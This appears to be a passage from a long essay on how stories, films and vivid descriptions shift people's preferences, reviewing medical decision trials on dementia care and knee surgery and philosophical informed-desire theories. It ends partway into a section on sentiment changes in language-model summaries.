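Reviews of later research disagree about whether stories or statistics are more persuasive. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* cites two reviews that favoured stories and a meta-analysis that favoured statistics. The subject of the message may explain part of the disagreement. A meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues, summarised in *Narrative visualizations*, found that stories were more likely to outdo statistics on health questions, especially when people were making a personal decision or facing a serious threat. The knee patient's decision is both medical and personal, so a story should work well on her. Someone deciding whether her town should build a swimming pool may respond more to figures.

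*Verbal Persuasion in Marketing*, a meta-analysis of 229 effects from 129 studies, found that people's responses to a product were more closely related to their absorption in a story than to critical thought. These are correlations within audiences, and a runner who already likes a brand's shoes may be more easily absorbed in a story about wearing them. The result therefore doesn't show that an advertiser would sell more shoes by replacing a list of facts with a story.

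*Narrative visualizations* cites an experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues in which people were less likely to notice a flawed conclusion in a science news report if the report included an anecdote. By contrast, Smith and Shaffer found that relevant vivid detail helped readers tell strong arguments from weak ones. In the Rodriguez experiment, people may have treated the anecdote as separate evidence, which made the flaw in the study seem less important.

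### Testimonials next to stated success rates

Comparing a story with a statistic changes both the facts and their presentation. A better test gives everybody the same statistics and varies only the stories. Peter Ubel and colleagues did this in 2001, when they asked people to choose between two treatments for heart disease. All participants read each treatment's success rate and testimonials from patients. The mix of good and bad testimonials changed which treatment people chose.

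*Making decisions in a complex information environment* describes a later experiment in which Angela Fagerlin, Ubel and others found the same pattern. Two groups received identical statistics about how well the treatments worked, along with anecdotes that matched those statistics to different degrees. The anecdotes significantly influenced which treatments people chose.

If a patient believes a treatment's stated success rate of 75 in 100, she learns nothing more about that rate from a second success story, which shows only that someone chose to print it. She could still learn from stories what success and failure are like, but one good account of each might be enough for that. If the number of stories changes her choice, she is most likely using them to estimate her chances.

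*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (2024) reports similar results from experiments on vitamin B-12 injections, a supposed cure for chronic headaches. Some people saw only summary statistics, while others also saw a story about a patient whom the injections had helped or failed to help. Although the stories contained nothing that the statistics didn't already cover, they affected people's decisions, in some experiments even when people had a decision aid.

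Stories can shift preferences even when nobody intends to persuade. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (2024) describes an experiment by Betsch and colleagues in which accounts of side effects made vaccination seem riskier and reduced people's intentions to be vaccinated. It also criticises a decision aid about medical screening whose makers were trying to be impartial, because its stories described good experiences and omitted any discomfort.

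One remedy is to match the mix of stories to the statistics, but this can take more stories than most patients would read. Presenting one happy and one unhappy patient for every treatment would suggest that each works half the time. To match the knee leaflet's figures of 70%, 25% and 5%, an editor would need 20 stories: 14 of improvement, 5 of no change and 1 of a bad result.

Even then, the editor would have to choose which 14 improved patients to include. The 70 who improved include both the woman who walked to the shops and a man whose pain fell from severe to slightly less severe. A set of stories can therefore have the right number of successes and still give a false idea of how much patients usually improve when treatment succeeds.

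### A film of a patient with dementia

Film might help most when people must decide about a condition they have never experienced. In advance care planning, people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide for themselves. This planning is important for advanced dementia because patients at that stage can seldom take part in decisions about their care.

*Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial with 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read everyone a description of advanced dementia, explaining that it is incurable and that patients cannot communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Of the participants, 94 then watched a two-minute film of a woman with the condition. She doesn't respond when people try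 to talk to her, and she is pushed in a wheelchair and fed puréed food.

Participants then chose the goal of care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Life-prolonging care included resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care allowed hospital admission and antibiotics but not resuscitation. Comfort care aimed only to relieve symptoms.

| | Description only | Description and film |
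|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Average knowledge score (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Changed preference within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The presentation effect for comfort care is 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 34), which is large for two minutes of film. People might really face the choice between these options. For the six-week figures, the researchers interviewed by telephone the 89 per cent of each group they could reach.

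Volandes and colleagues conclude that the film made decisions more informed and more consistent over time. Their main evidence that people were better informed is a knowledge score from five true-or-false questions, which asked whether advanced dementia is curable and whether patients can communicate, recognise their families, walk and feed themselves. The questions test whether people remember the description, and a person could answer all five correctly without much idea of what life with advanced dementia is like. They don't cover what the treatments involve or how often they succeed.

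The film's soundtrack repeated the description that the interviewer had just read aloud, so people who watched it heard the facts twice, while the others heard them once. Some of the difference in knowledge, and perhaps in preferences, may come from this repetition. A third group that heard the description twice without pictures would have shown how much repetition contributed.

The stability of the preferences is more impressive, but it needs a correction. If almost everyone in a group chooses comfort care, most people will give the same answer twice even if their answers are partly random. Researchers allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

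κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The value was 0.79 for people who saw the film and 0.35 for the rest, so the greater stability was not just a result of more people choosing comfort care.

More than a quarter of the group that only heard the description gave a different answer six weeks later. That is a reason to worry about their answers, because an unstable preference is a poor guide to what someone wants. But a stable preference can still rest on a mistake, since people might remember a frightening, unrepresentative film for years and keep giving the same answer because of it. Six weeks is also short compared with the years that may pass before anyone acts on the choice.

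The trial offers one more hint that the film improved understanding. People with better health literacy were more likely to choose comfort care whichever group they were in, so the film moved people towards the choice that the more literate already favoured. However, health literacy was correlated with education, good health and being white, any of which could bring different values. The literacy test also scored only how well people pronounced medical words.

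The interviewers knew which participants had seen the film. One of them, the lead researcher, had also shot and edited it, and he made all the follow-up calls. He and his colleagues used fixed scripts to reduce any influence on the answers, but a replication by interviewers with no stake in the film would be more convincing.

### One patient, two films

Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that a film-maker can favour a particular perspective, and that their film showed only one patient, a white woman. Showing more patients would help, but the choice of scenes would still matter, as an experiment in Germany found.

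In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018) cut two films, each six and a half minutes long, from the same documentary about an elderly woman with dementia. One showed everyday situations she could no longer manage, and her family described in a voice-over what she had lost. The other showed her doing tasks she could still do, without comparing her with her earlier self, though her dementia was obvious.

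The researchers asked 185 women to imagine having advanced dementia and to say whether they would want life-saving treatment in five emergencies. The women then watched one of the films and answered again. Those whose film showed the woman's remaining abilities were more willing to accept treatment (d = 0.45, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.74). The difference was clear for antibiotics against pneumonia (d = 0.54) and surgery for an aneurysm about to burst (d = 0.48), both of which could restore the patient's physical health. The difference was not reliable for a feeding tube, chemotherapy that would add a year of life, or artificial feeding in a coma.

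Both films showed the same real person, and what each showed was true. But a viewer of either film can say afterwards that she has seen what dementia is like, when she has seen only the part the editor selected. This is a serious problem for the argument that a film gives people a more objective view than a description does.

Volhard and colleagues interpret their result as showing that positive images can correct a bias against life with dementia. They note that people with dementia may adapt to it, and may not compare their present lives with what they have lost. If so, healthy people imagining dementia will tend to overestimate how bad it is for the patient. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because it didn't measure how the woman in the documentary or anyone else with dementia felt about their own life. The film about her abilities could equally have made viewers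 too optimistic. The experiment also didn't test whether either film had a lasting effect.

Like the Boston film, later ones often emphasize what patients have lost. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a 2025 review, found that video was the most widely used technology in such aids. The main features of advanced dementia covered in the American videos were its incurable progression and patients' inability to communicate, walk or feed themselves. Leaving out these central medical facts would badly mislead people. But what patients still enjoy also bears on the decision, and it is harder to show in two minutes.

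### Later trials with patients and families

The participants in these two experiments imagined a condition that most of them would never have, but a 2016 trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues involved 246 hospital patients who already had advanced heart failure. According to *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a meta-analysis, 68 per cent of those who saw a six-minute video preferred to forgo resuscitation, compared with 35 per cent of those who only heard a description. The video group also had higher knowledge scores (4.1 against 3.0).

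This 33-point gap shows that video can accompany large differences in preference among people facing an urgent decision. The patients who saw the video also received a checklist about planning their care, which may explain part of the gap. Many people know resuscitation mainly from television, so a video about it has more misconceptions to correct than a video about a familiar treatment would.

Families' decisions have been harder to influence. Hanson and colleagues (2017) studied 302 nursing-home residents with advanced dementia and the relatives who made decisions for them. Some relatives watched an 18-minute video about goals of care and then had a structured meeting with staff. *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, reports that after three months these relatives agreed with the clinicians about the goals of care no more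 often than the other relatives did. By nine months, or by the resident's death if that came sooner, 88 per cent of them believed they agreed with the staff, compared with 71 per cent of the others.

This trial measured agreement with clinicians rather than a change in preference, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Boston trial. It does suggest that the benefits of a video may depend on the conversation that follows. Relatives who had both the video and the meeting also rated the quality of communication slightly higher.

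### Video and text in politics

The medical trials added film to a spoken description, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the extra material. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They took 72 persuasive political clips and showed 7,609 Americans either the video, a detailed transcript, or neither.

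Wittenberg and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe that an event really happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it. But video had only a small advantage over text in changing people's attitudes and intentions, and that advantage was similar across messages and groups of people.

A film about dementia shifted preferences by 22 points, while political video barely improves on a transcript. This may be partly because many Americans already have opinions about political issues, whereas few healthy people have a settled view about resuscitation in advanced dementia. Another difference is that a campaign video usually shows someone making an argument, which a transcript preserves. The dementia film shows a woman in a wheelchair who makes no argument, and what viewers learn from her face and movements would be difficult to put in a transcript.

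Wittenberg told MIT News that researchers need to understand how people respond to political video before they can find ways to combat deepfakes (convincing fabricated videos). Her results suggest that the main risk from a deepfake is that people will believe it. A false belief that a candidate took a bribe could change many votes, even if a credible written report of the bribe would have changed just as many.

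### Beliefs, understanding and wants

These experiments can now be sorted, tentatively, by how each description seems to have changed people's preferences.

| Result | Most likely route | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gifts to Rokia | Belief about what a gift would achieve | The lesson also removed the gap, without adding facts about hunger |
| Larger gifts to a family already selected | A change in what people want | "Has selected" may suggest that building will start sooner |
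| Treatment choices that follow the mix of testimonials | Mistaken belief about the chances of success | Stories may also help people grasp each outcome |
| More comfort care after the Boston film | Belief and understanding | Fear or disgust could have the same effect |
| Different wishes after the two German films | Belief about daily life with dementia | The family's voice-over may have affected viewers' feelings directly |
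| More belief in events on video | Belief, with little effect on preferences | Most of the messages concerned familiar issues |

The difference in the first row may need no explanation, since it has failed to replicate. If descriptions of individuals do sometimes affect giving, they may do so by directing attention. *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving*, a working paper with preregistered online and field experiments, proposes that a cue containing no new information can change what donors believe about a charity by making some of the charity's features more prominent.

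The Boston film is the hardest case to classify. Its knowledge scores show that beliefs changed, but not that this caused the change in preferences. Volandes and colleagues could have tested this by comparing people with the same score. If those who answered all five questions correctly were still more likely to choose comfort care after the film, something other than the tested facts must have influenced them.

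They also asked participants whether they had known someone with advanced dementia. If the film works by giving people the understanding that comes from seeing the illness up close, those who had known a patient should also have favoured comfort care. But such experience was not among the factors associated with that choice, which gives some reason to doubt that the film simply supplied what experience would have taught. With only 200 participants, however, the trial could have missed a modest association, and knowing a patient slightly may teach less than two minutes of well-chosen film.

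## Whether preferences formed on vivid information are better ones

People who watched the Boston film about dementia gave steadier answers than people who only heard a description, and more of them wanted comfort care. Whether their preferences were better depends on what makes one preference better than another. A common answer in philosophy is that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the facts, rather than on what she wants now. Several philosophers add that she must know the facts vividly, because she could otherwise recite them without grasping what they would mean for her.

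Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives two examples of people whose present wants are a poor guide. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, but would love it if he tried it. The woman lacks a fact, whereas the other person could read everything written about pineapples and still not know how much he would like one.

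### Brandt's test

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt proposed judging whether a desire is rational by whether it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information, represented in an "ideally vivid" way and at an appropriate time. Brandt considered a desire irrational if this process would extinguish it, and rational otherwise.

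Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading. Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. He excluded the prestige of the person speaking, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because each could bring in somebody's values along with the facts.

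Suppose the knee patient dreads operations because her grandfather died in hospital when she was six. Brandt believed that people learn many of their desires and aversions through associations like this. To apply his test, she would repeatedly picture what happens to 100 people like her after the operation, at times when she can concentrate. If doing this would remove the dread, the dread is irrational by his test. None of the stories and films described so far comes close to this procedure. People usually read or saw them only once, and a surgeon who recommends an operation has the kind of prestige that Brandt wanted to exclude.

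The test gives odd results for desires that facts don't affect. Sennett's examples are a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the dangers, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Both desires count as rational if vivid information wouldn't remove them. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life may resist the process and so pass the test. His defenders might say that the alcoholic hasn't really appreciated the facts, but Sennett replies that this is speculation unless there is evidence for it besides the drinking.

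Sennett suggests three categories. Desires that the process would alter are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it would leave alone are neither. This is an improvement, since an alcoholic's craving no longer counts as rational merely because it survives the process. Many harmless tastes, such as a liking for tea, would also be neither rational nor irrational, which seems about right.

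Another problem is that repetition can change a desire without teaching the person anything. A patient who pictures a surgical scar every morning for a month may stop minding it simply because she is used to it. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that Brandt confuses this kind of conditioning with deliberation. In her view, his test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but leaves open which desires are rational. She seems right that whether a desire survives the test doesn't show how well the person has understood the facts.

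### Why an adviser should be vividly informed

Peter Railton's 1986 theory relies on advice instead of therapy. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes his definition, in which a person looks at his own life while "fully and vividly informed" about it and makes no errors of reasoning. What is good for him is what he would then want his actual self to want.

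Railton's definition concerns what the informed self wants for the actual self, because the two may have different tastes. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self may long to work on a difficult problem, but that desire is little evidence of what would make the labourer's own life go well.

David Lewis's account requires less information. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, he defined a value as something that people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, by which he meant full "imaginative acquaintance" with it. Sobel notes that this requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact. On Lewis's view, the knee patient needs an accurate idea of what the year after the operation would be like but needn't know the chemistry of the anaesthetic.

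All these theories hold that a person's desires determine what is good for her. David Enoch argued in 2005 that anyone who believes this has no good reason to correct the desires first. People replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time that the watch might otherwise fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct, and a new battery would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires determine her good, improving them seems pointless unless something else has already settled what is good for her.

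Sobel answers that the improved desire is better because it rests on a more accurate impression of what the option would be like. He compares the process to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They want each spoonful to give her an accurate impression, and don't need a view about which flavour she ought to prefer. Similarly, a desire formed on a false impression is for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". Henry Sidgwick had described the ideal a century earlier as "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

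The best argument for vivid information is that it can give people more accurate expectations of what they are choosing. A story about recovering from knee surgery improves a patient's preference if it helps her predict her own recovery, but not if it only excites or frightens her. These two effects are easy to confuse because both may produce the same choice and the same strong feelings.

It applies most clearly to decisions about one's own life. A voter choosing between prisons and schools is not mainly predicting her own experiences. She would need an accurate idea of what each policy would be like for prisoners, pupils and victims of crime, and would then have to decide how much each group's experience matters, which no forecast could settle.

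### Velleman's objection

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, questioned whether there is any such thing as the desire that vivid information would produce. His objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Facts reach the mind only through some representation, such as a sentence, a diagram or a photograph.
2. Different true representations of the same facts can arouse different desires in the same person.
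3. The facts themselves don't single out one representation as the correct one.
4. Therefore "what she would want if she vividly represented the facts" does not pick out one set of desires.

Let W(F, r) be what a person wants after taking in the facts F through the representation r. Brandt's definition works if W(F, r) is the same for every ideally vivid r, or if only one r is ideal. The second premise implies that W(F, r) is not the same for every ideally vivid r, and the third implies that there is not just one ideal r.

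The first premise is hard to dispute. A patient can read "5 in 100", look at a diagram with 5 of 100 figures shaded, or remember a neighbour whose operation failed, but she can't take in the fact without it having some form. Brandt's ban on evaluative language doesn't change this, because someone still has to choose among the remaining words and pictures.

The experiments on wording and film only partly support the second premise, because they nearly always compare people who have each received one short description, whereas Brandt had in mind someone who goes over all the relevant facts many times. The effect of the description might shrink under those conditions, as it did in the disease problem when people read both how many would be saved and how many would not. Nobody seems to have tested whether a large effect would remain after a thorough version of Brandt's procedure. Velleman's argument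 doesn't require the effect to be large or common, however. If even some preferences would still depend on the representation, the definition doesn't determine which of them are rational.

A defender of vivid information could attack the third premise by saying that the best representation of an experience is the experience itself. The best way to find out what pineapple tastes like is to eat some. This argument is weaker for the knee operation, which nobody can try before choosing. It fails for a probability, because each patient experiences one outcome and not a 5 per cent chance of ending up worse. Someone must therefore decide how to represent the chance, and a patient may respond differently to a number than to a diagram even if she understands both.

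A more promising reply, from Sobel's argument, is that the correct representations are the accurate ones. Two other objections to vivid information help show how far this reply succeeds, because an appeal to accuracy answers one more fully than the other.

### True facts that spoil a good preference

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), objected that dwelling on facts can make a person's desires worse. Cases like his are easy to construct. A man who enjoys eating with friends might never want to dine in company again if he vividly and repeatedly pictured the food being digested in everyone's stomachs. An honest official who has no wish to take a bribe might want to if she pictured in detail everything the money would buy.

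In Brandt's terms, the man's wish to eat with friends would be irrational because it wouldn't survive vivid awareness of a truth. Most people would say that his wish was sensible and that the exercise had given him a phobia. His case shows that a good desire can fail Brandt's test, just as the alcoholic's case showed that a bad one can pass it.

One answer is that digestion is irrelevant to the pleasure of dining with friends, but this requires a standard of relevance, which Brandt can't easily provide. On Piper's reading of his theory, information is relevant to a decision if it causally affects the decision. By that standard, the stomachs are relevant because picturing them puts the man off his dinner. If Brandt instead called a fact relevant only when it ought to affect the desire, he would be using the kind of evaluative judgement that his test was meant to replace.

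Sobel's appeal to accuracy handles this case better. The man already knows what dinner with friends is like, and he won't see anyone's stomach. The vivid image makes his forecast of the evening less accurate if it leads him to expect disgust he wouldn't otherwise have felt. The same goes for a knee patient who watches close-up footage of a surgeon sawing bone. The footage is true, but she learns almost nothing from it about what the operation would be like for her, because she will be under anaesthetic.

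The official is a harder case, because she may picture accurately what the money would buy. But accuracy is not enough if she pictures only some of what matters. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to picture the holidays and the new kitchen in detail while barely thinking about the people she would cheat.

### One adviser and many lives

Connie Rosati and Sobel both argued in the mid-1990s that nobody could be as well informed as these theories require. Suppose someone is deciding between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined indifference to them. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati argues that a person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one sort of person to the other that she would have no settled personality from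 which to prefer either life.

Sobel's example was a first kiss. To recommend one, an adviser would have to know what each possible first kiss would be like. But after experiencing one, she couldn't have another first kiss, so she couldn't find out what the others would have been like. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire theories were the most plausible theories of well-being, but he did not claim to have answered this objection.

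Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted for them. In one example, a blunt woman upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy that the woman lacks to understand how the friends feel, and may therefore want her to be more tactful. The woman may care no more about this than a person who hates chocolate would care that a chocolate-loving version of himself wants him to order the chocolate pie.

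Shemmer describes a related case in which the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The adviser then wants the actual person to convert too, though the person has no reason to do so. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would help, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to theories requiring complete information. They might not apply to a theory that required a person to know only as much as she is capable of knowing. That weaker requirement is enough for most ordinary decisions. The knee patient needs a reasonable idea of a few outcomes, all of which leave her much the same person, rather than an understanding of every life she could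 lead.

A healthy woman deciding about her future care needs to know what life with advanced dementia would be like for her, but someone living that life would have lost the abilities she is using to make the comparison. A film can show her how patients look and behave, but however many it showed, it couldn't give her a patient's point of view together with her own.

Similar objections came up in discussions of "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. The essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers how Sobel's criticisms apply to it, and suggests simulating several informed versions of a person and letting them vote. One commenter pointed out that the proposal is a method for approximating what is good, while ideal-adviser theories usually try to define it,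 but that some of the criticisms may still apply. An approximation can tolerate a few gaps that a definition can't, but someone would still have to choose how to present the facts to each simulated person.

### Accurate images and intense ones

If vividness is supposed to help people form accurate expectations, it matters what vividness is. Kind considers several features that might make a mental image vivid, and rejects each of them:

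- **Clarity.** When she pictures her husband while he is away, the image is less clear than seeing him, but it isn't blurry in the way her bedside clock is when she wakes up.
- **Detail.** Few people who imagine a tiger could say how many stripes it has. An imagined black panther has no stripes to leave out, but the tiger may still be the more vivid of the two.
- **Brightness.** People can imagine a dimly lit room as vividly as a bright one.
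- **Colour.** The shower scene in *Psycho* can be vivid in the imagination even though it is in black and white.

A combination of these features might work better, but nobody has said how to weigh them, and Kind doubts that anyone could. She recommends that philosophers stop using the notion of vividness. If she is right, phrases such as "ideally vivid" and "fully and vividly informed" are too unclear to define a rational desire, whether or not Velleman's objection succeeds.

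We can accept most of this and still keep two narrower notions: the accuracy of a mental image, meaning how closely it resembles what a person would perceive, and the intensity of an imagined experience, including its emotions and bodily sensations. One can be high when the other is low. Elspeth Jajdelska and colleagues argued in 2011 that an accurate list of someone's features does little to make readers feel they are looking at a face, and that describing its movement and emotional character does more.

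How accurately someone needs to imagine something depends on the question she is trying to answer. To work out whether her boxes will fit in a van, she has to imagine their sizes correctly but not their colours. She needs to imagine little besides colour to judge whether a painting will match her curtains. A description can also be intense because of details that aren't part of the experience it describes. For example, comparing a worn knee to a rusted hinge may make a patient wince, even though people with worn knees don't feel rust.

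Sobel's argument supports accuracy but does not generally support intensity. Intensity can improve accuracy, however, when the outcome is itself intense. A patient who imagines severe pain with complete calm has an inaccurate forecast, and a more upsetting description might correct it. A description of mild stiffness that upset her as much would make her forecast worse. The feeling a description produces should fit the outcome, so neither calm nor moving descriptions are always better.

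Requiring vivid presentations to be accurate therefore answers part of Velleman's third premise. It rules out the hinge as a guide to what the operation would be like, and footage that makes a patient expect to see her own bones. But many accurate representations remain. Two such films of the same woman with dementia made viewers' preferences diverge. Even if all the footage were shown, an editor would have to choose its order, and a viewer couldn't keep six hours of film in mind while deciding.

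### Making every outcome equally vivid

Brandt saw part of this problem. According to Piper, he advised people to bring the possible outcomes and their probabilities to mind "as vividly (and equally)" as they could, but admitted that a finite mind can't represent everything adequately at once. Equal vividness would help the official, who would have to picture the people she cheated as clearly as her new kitchen. It would also prevent a leaflet from pairing a glowing account of the operation with one dull line about exercises.

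It can create a different bias when outcomes have unequal chances. Suppose the knee leaflet describes its three outcomes, which have chances of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, equally vividly, and the patient's attention pulls her sense of each probability p slightly towards one third. The weight she gives an outcome is then

w = (1 − a)p + a/3,

where a is the strength of the pull. With her earlier values of 10, −2 and −20, the operation is worth

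U(operation) = 5.5(1 − a) − 4a = 5.5 − 9.5a.

The exercises are worth 5 to her, so a pull of just over 0.05 is enough to reverse her preference. At a = 0.2 the operation is worth only 3.6 to her, and she would reject it because three equally striking accounts had made a rare outcome seem common, even though each account was accurate and the leaflet gave the correct figures.

The writer could instead make each account as vivid as its outcome is likely. The patient would then have a better sense of the chances, but she would hardly know what the worst result is like, which may be what she most needs to understand. Equally vivid accounts would show her what each outcome is like but give her a worse sense of the chances. A writer can avoid this conflict only by explaining what the outcomes are like separately from how likely they are, and checking that readers haven't taken the number or force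 of the descriptions as evidence about the chances.

There is also no scale for checking that two descriptions are equally vivid. Readers can rate them, but a writer who matches the ratings by making daily leg raises seem as eventful as surgery will describe the exercises less accurately. When equal vividness and accuracy conflict, Sobel's argument supports putting accuracy first.

### Leaving some preferences undetermined

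The remaining reply is to accept Velleman's conclusion for only some preferences. One could say that a person has an informed preference for x over y if she would prefer x whichever accurate representation of the facts she received. If her preference would depend on which one she received, her informed preference between x and y is undetermined.

This resembles an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which Fumagalli (2025) uses in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* to defend informed preferences. In their approach, one option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice varies with circumstances that don't matter to her welfare, it is undetermined which option is better for her. But an observer can set aside a choice that rests on a demonstrable mistake about the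 options.

If the knee patient would choose the operation after reading the leaflet, after reading the woman's account and after watching a film of several patients, her preference doesn't depend on the presentation, and a surgeon can rely on it. If she would choose the exercises only after watching the film, the surgeon should first find out whether the film corrected a mistake or caused one. If it did neither, her wishes wouldn't settle which treatment she should have.

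A drawback of this reply is that adding a representation to R can reduce the number of settled preferences but never increase it. With a large enough set, few might remain. Limiting R to accurate representations prevents someone from unsettling every preference with a disgusting photograph, but people will disagree about borderline cases. How much would be left undetermined is partly an empirical question. The average effects of vivid wording and metaphor are small, which suggests that most people's preferences would often survive a change of style. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and even a small effect could change the preference of someone who was nearly indifferent.

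McKenzie and colleagues argue, in their defence of framing effects, that people's values are often too imprecise to rank every pair of options. If they are right, indeterminacy is also less troubling. Velleman's objection is a serious problem for a theory that defines a person's good by a complete ranking, but it matters less to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient's choice is reasonably secure.

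### Whether a preference lies underneath the frames

When people choose differently under different descriptions of the same options, many economists treat the difference as a mistake and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes that each person has a perfectly rational inner agent and that ordinary psychology distorts that agent's preferences. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

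In one experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while those choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether the owners valued it too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Infante and colleagues attribute this to hungry people imagining future hunger more vividly. They say the experiment doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the more rational choice.

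Sobel's argument can be taken slightly further. A hungry worker choosing a snack for late afternoon may have a more accurate idea of how much she will enjoy the chocolate. If the snack will arrive after lunch, she may overestimate her enjoyment. In either case, even if she accurately predicts both the enjoyment and the health effects, she still has to decide how much weight to give each.

Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and what the fruit would do for his health. Unless there is a correct formula for trading one against the other, he may still have no overall preference, and he could then take whichever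 is at the front without error. The economist Michael Bacharach put the general point in terms of frames: "For decision theory, there are no unproblematically given 'same things'."

Fumagalli replies that informed preferences don't require an inner agent. An economist can check whether a person's preference rests on accurate information and fits with her other preferences, without assuming that it was already hidden in her mind. When her valuations vary between frames, the economist can often give a lower and an upper limit. If a student valued the mug at $3 in one situation and $7 in the other, for example, the economist might say that she values it at between $3 and $7.

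This is a good reply to the charge that informed preferences must rest on a dubious psychology. But accepting it means conceding much of the critics' point, since a range is not a single true preference that stays the same however the choice is framed. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who unknowingly picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake by her own standards. The two sides disagree mainly about how many choices are like the electricity tariff rather than the cake.

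Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, provided a case that both sides can claim. He was asked to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. One way to describe them is as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
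| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage first saw the gambles described by their probabilities alone, and he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This pattern, known as the Allais paradox, violates his own theory, as the table shows. In each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets give no reason to choose either one, and the choice on the first 11 tickets is the same in both pairs. After setting the problem out this way, Savage changed his mind and preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, though he still felt the attraction of his original choices.

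He regarded this as correcting an error. A critic could say that he had replaced one frame with another and constructed a new preference to suit his theory. The table makes it easier to see a relation between the gambles that the probabilities had obscured, which is a reason to trust it more than the first description. But it also draws attention away from the fact that Gamble 1 is the only one with a guaranteed prize, which may be exactly what matters to someone who cares about certainty.

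One description can be better than another without revealing a preference that already existed. For decisions about future experiences, researchers could test more directly than they have which description gives people more accurate expectations. They could give patients already booked for knee surgery either a leaflet or a set of stories, ask them to predict their pain and daily activities a year later, and see which group's predictions were closer to what happened. The test depends on patients being able to report how they are, so it wouldn't work for advanced dementia, where patients can no longer say whether a film prepared them for the condition.

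## How AI systems reword facts and what that does to readers

A patient who asks a chatbot about a knee operation usually gets a new description of facts that others have already written about. The language model behind the chatbot (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) determines which facts the answer includes and how they are worded. Researchers have compared models' summaries with the original texts, and a few have tested whether the differences change what readers choose.

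### What changes between a text and its summary

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The score for a model is the share of its summaries with a different label from the original:

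φ = (number of texts whose label changed) / (number of texts).

| Model | Label changed, reviews | Label changed, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
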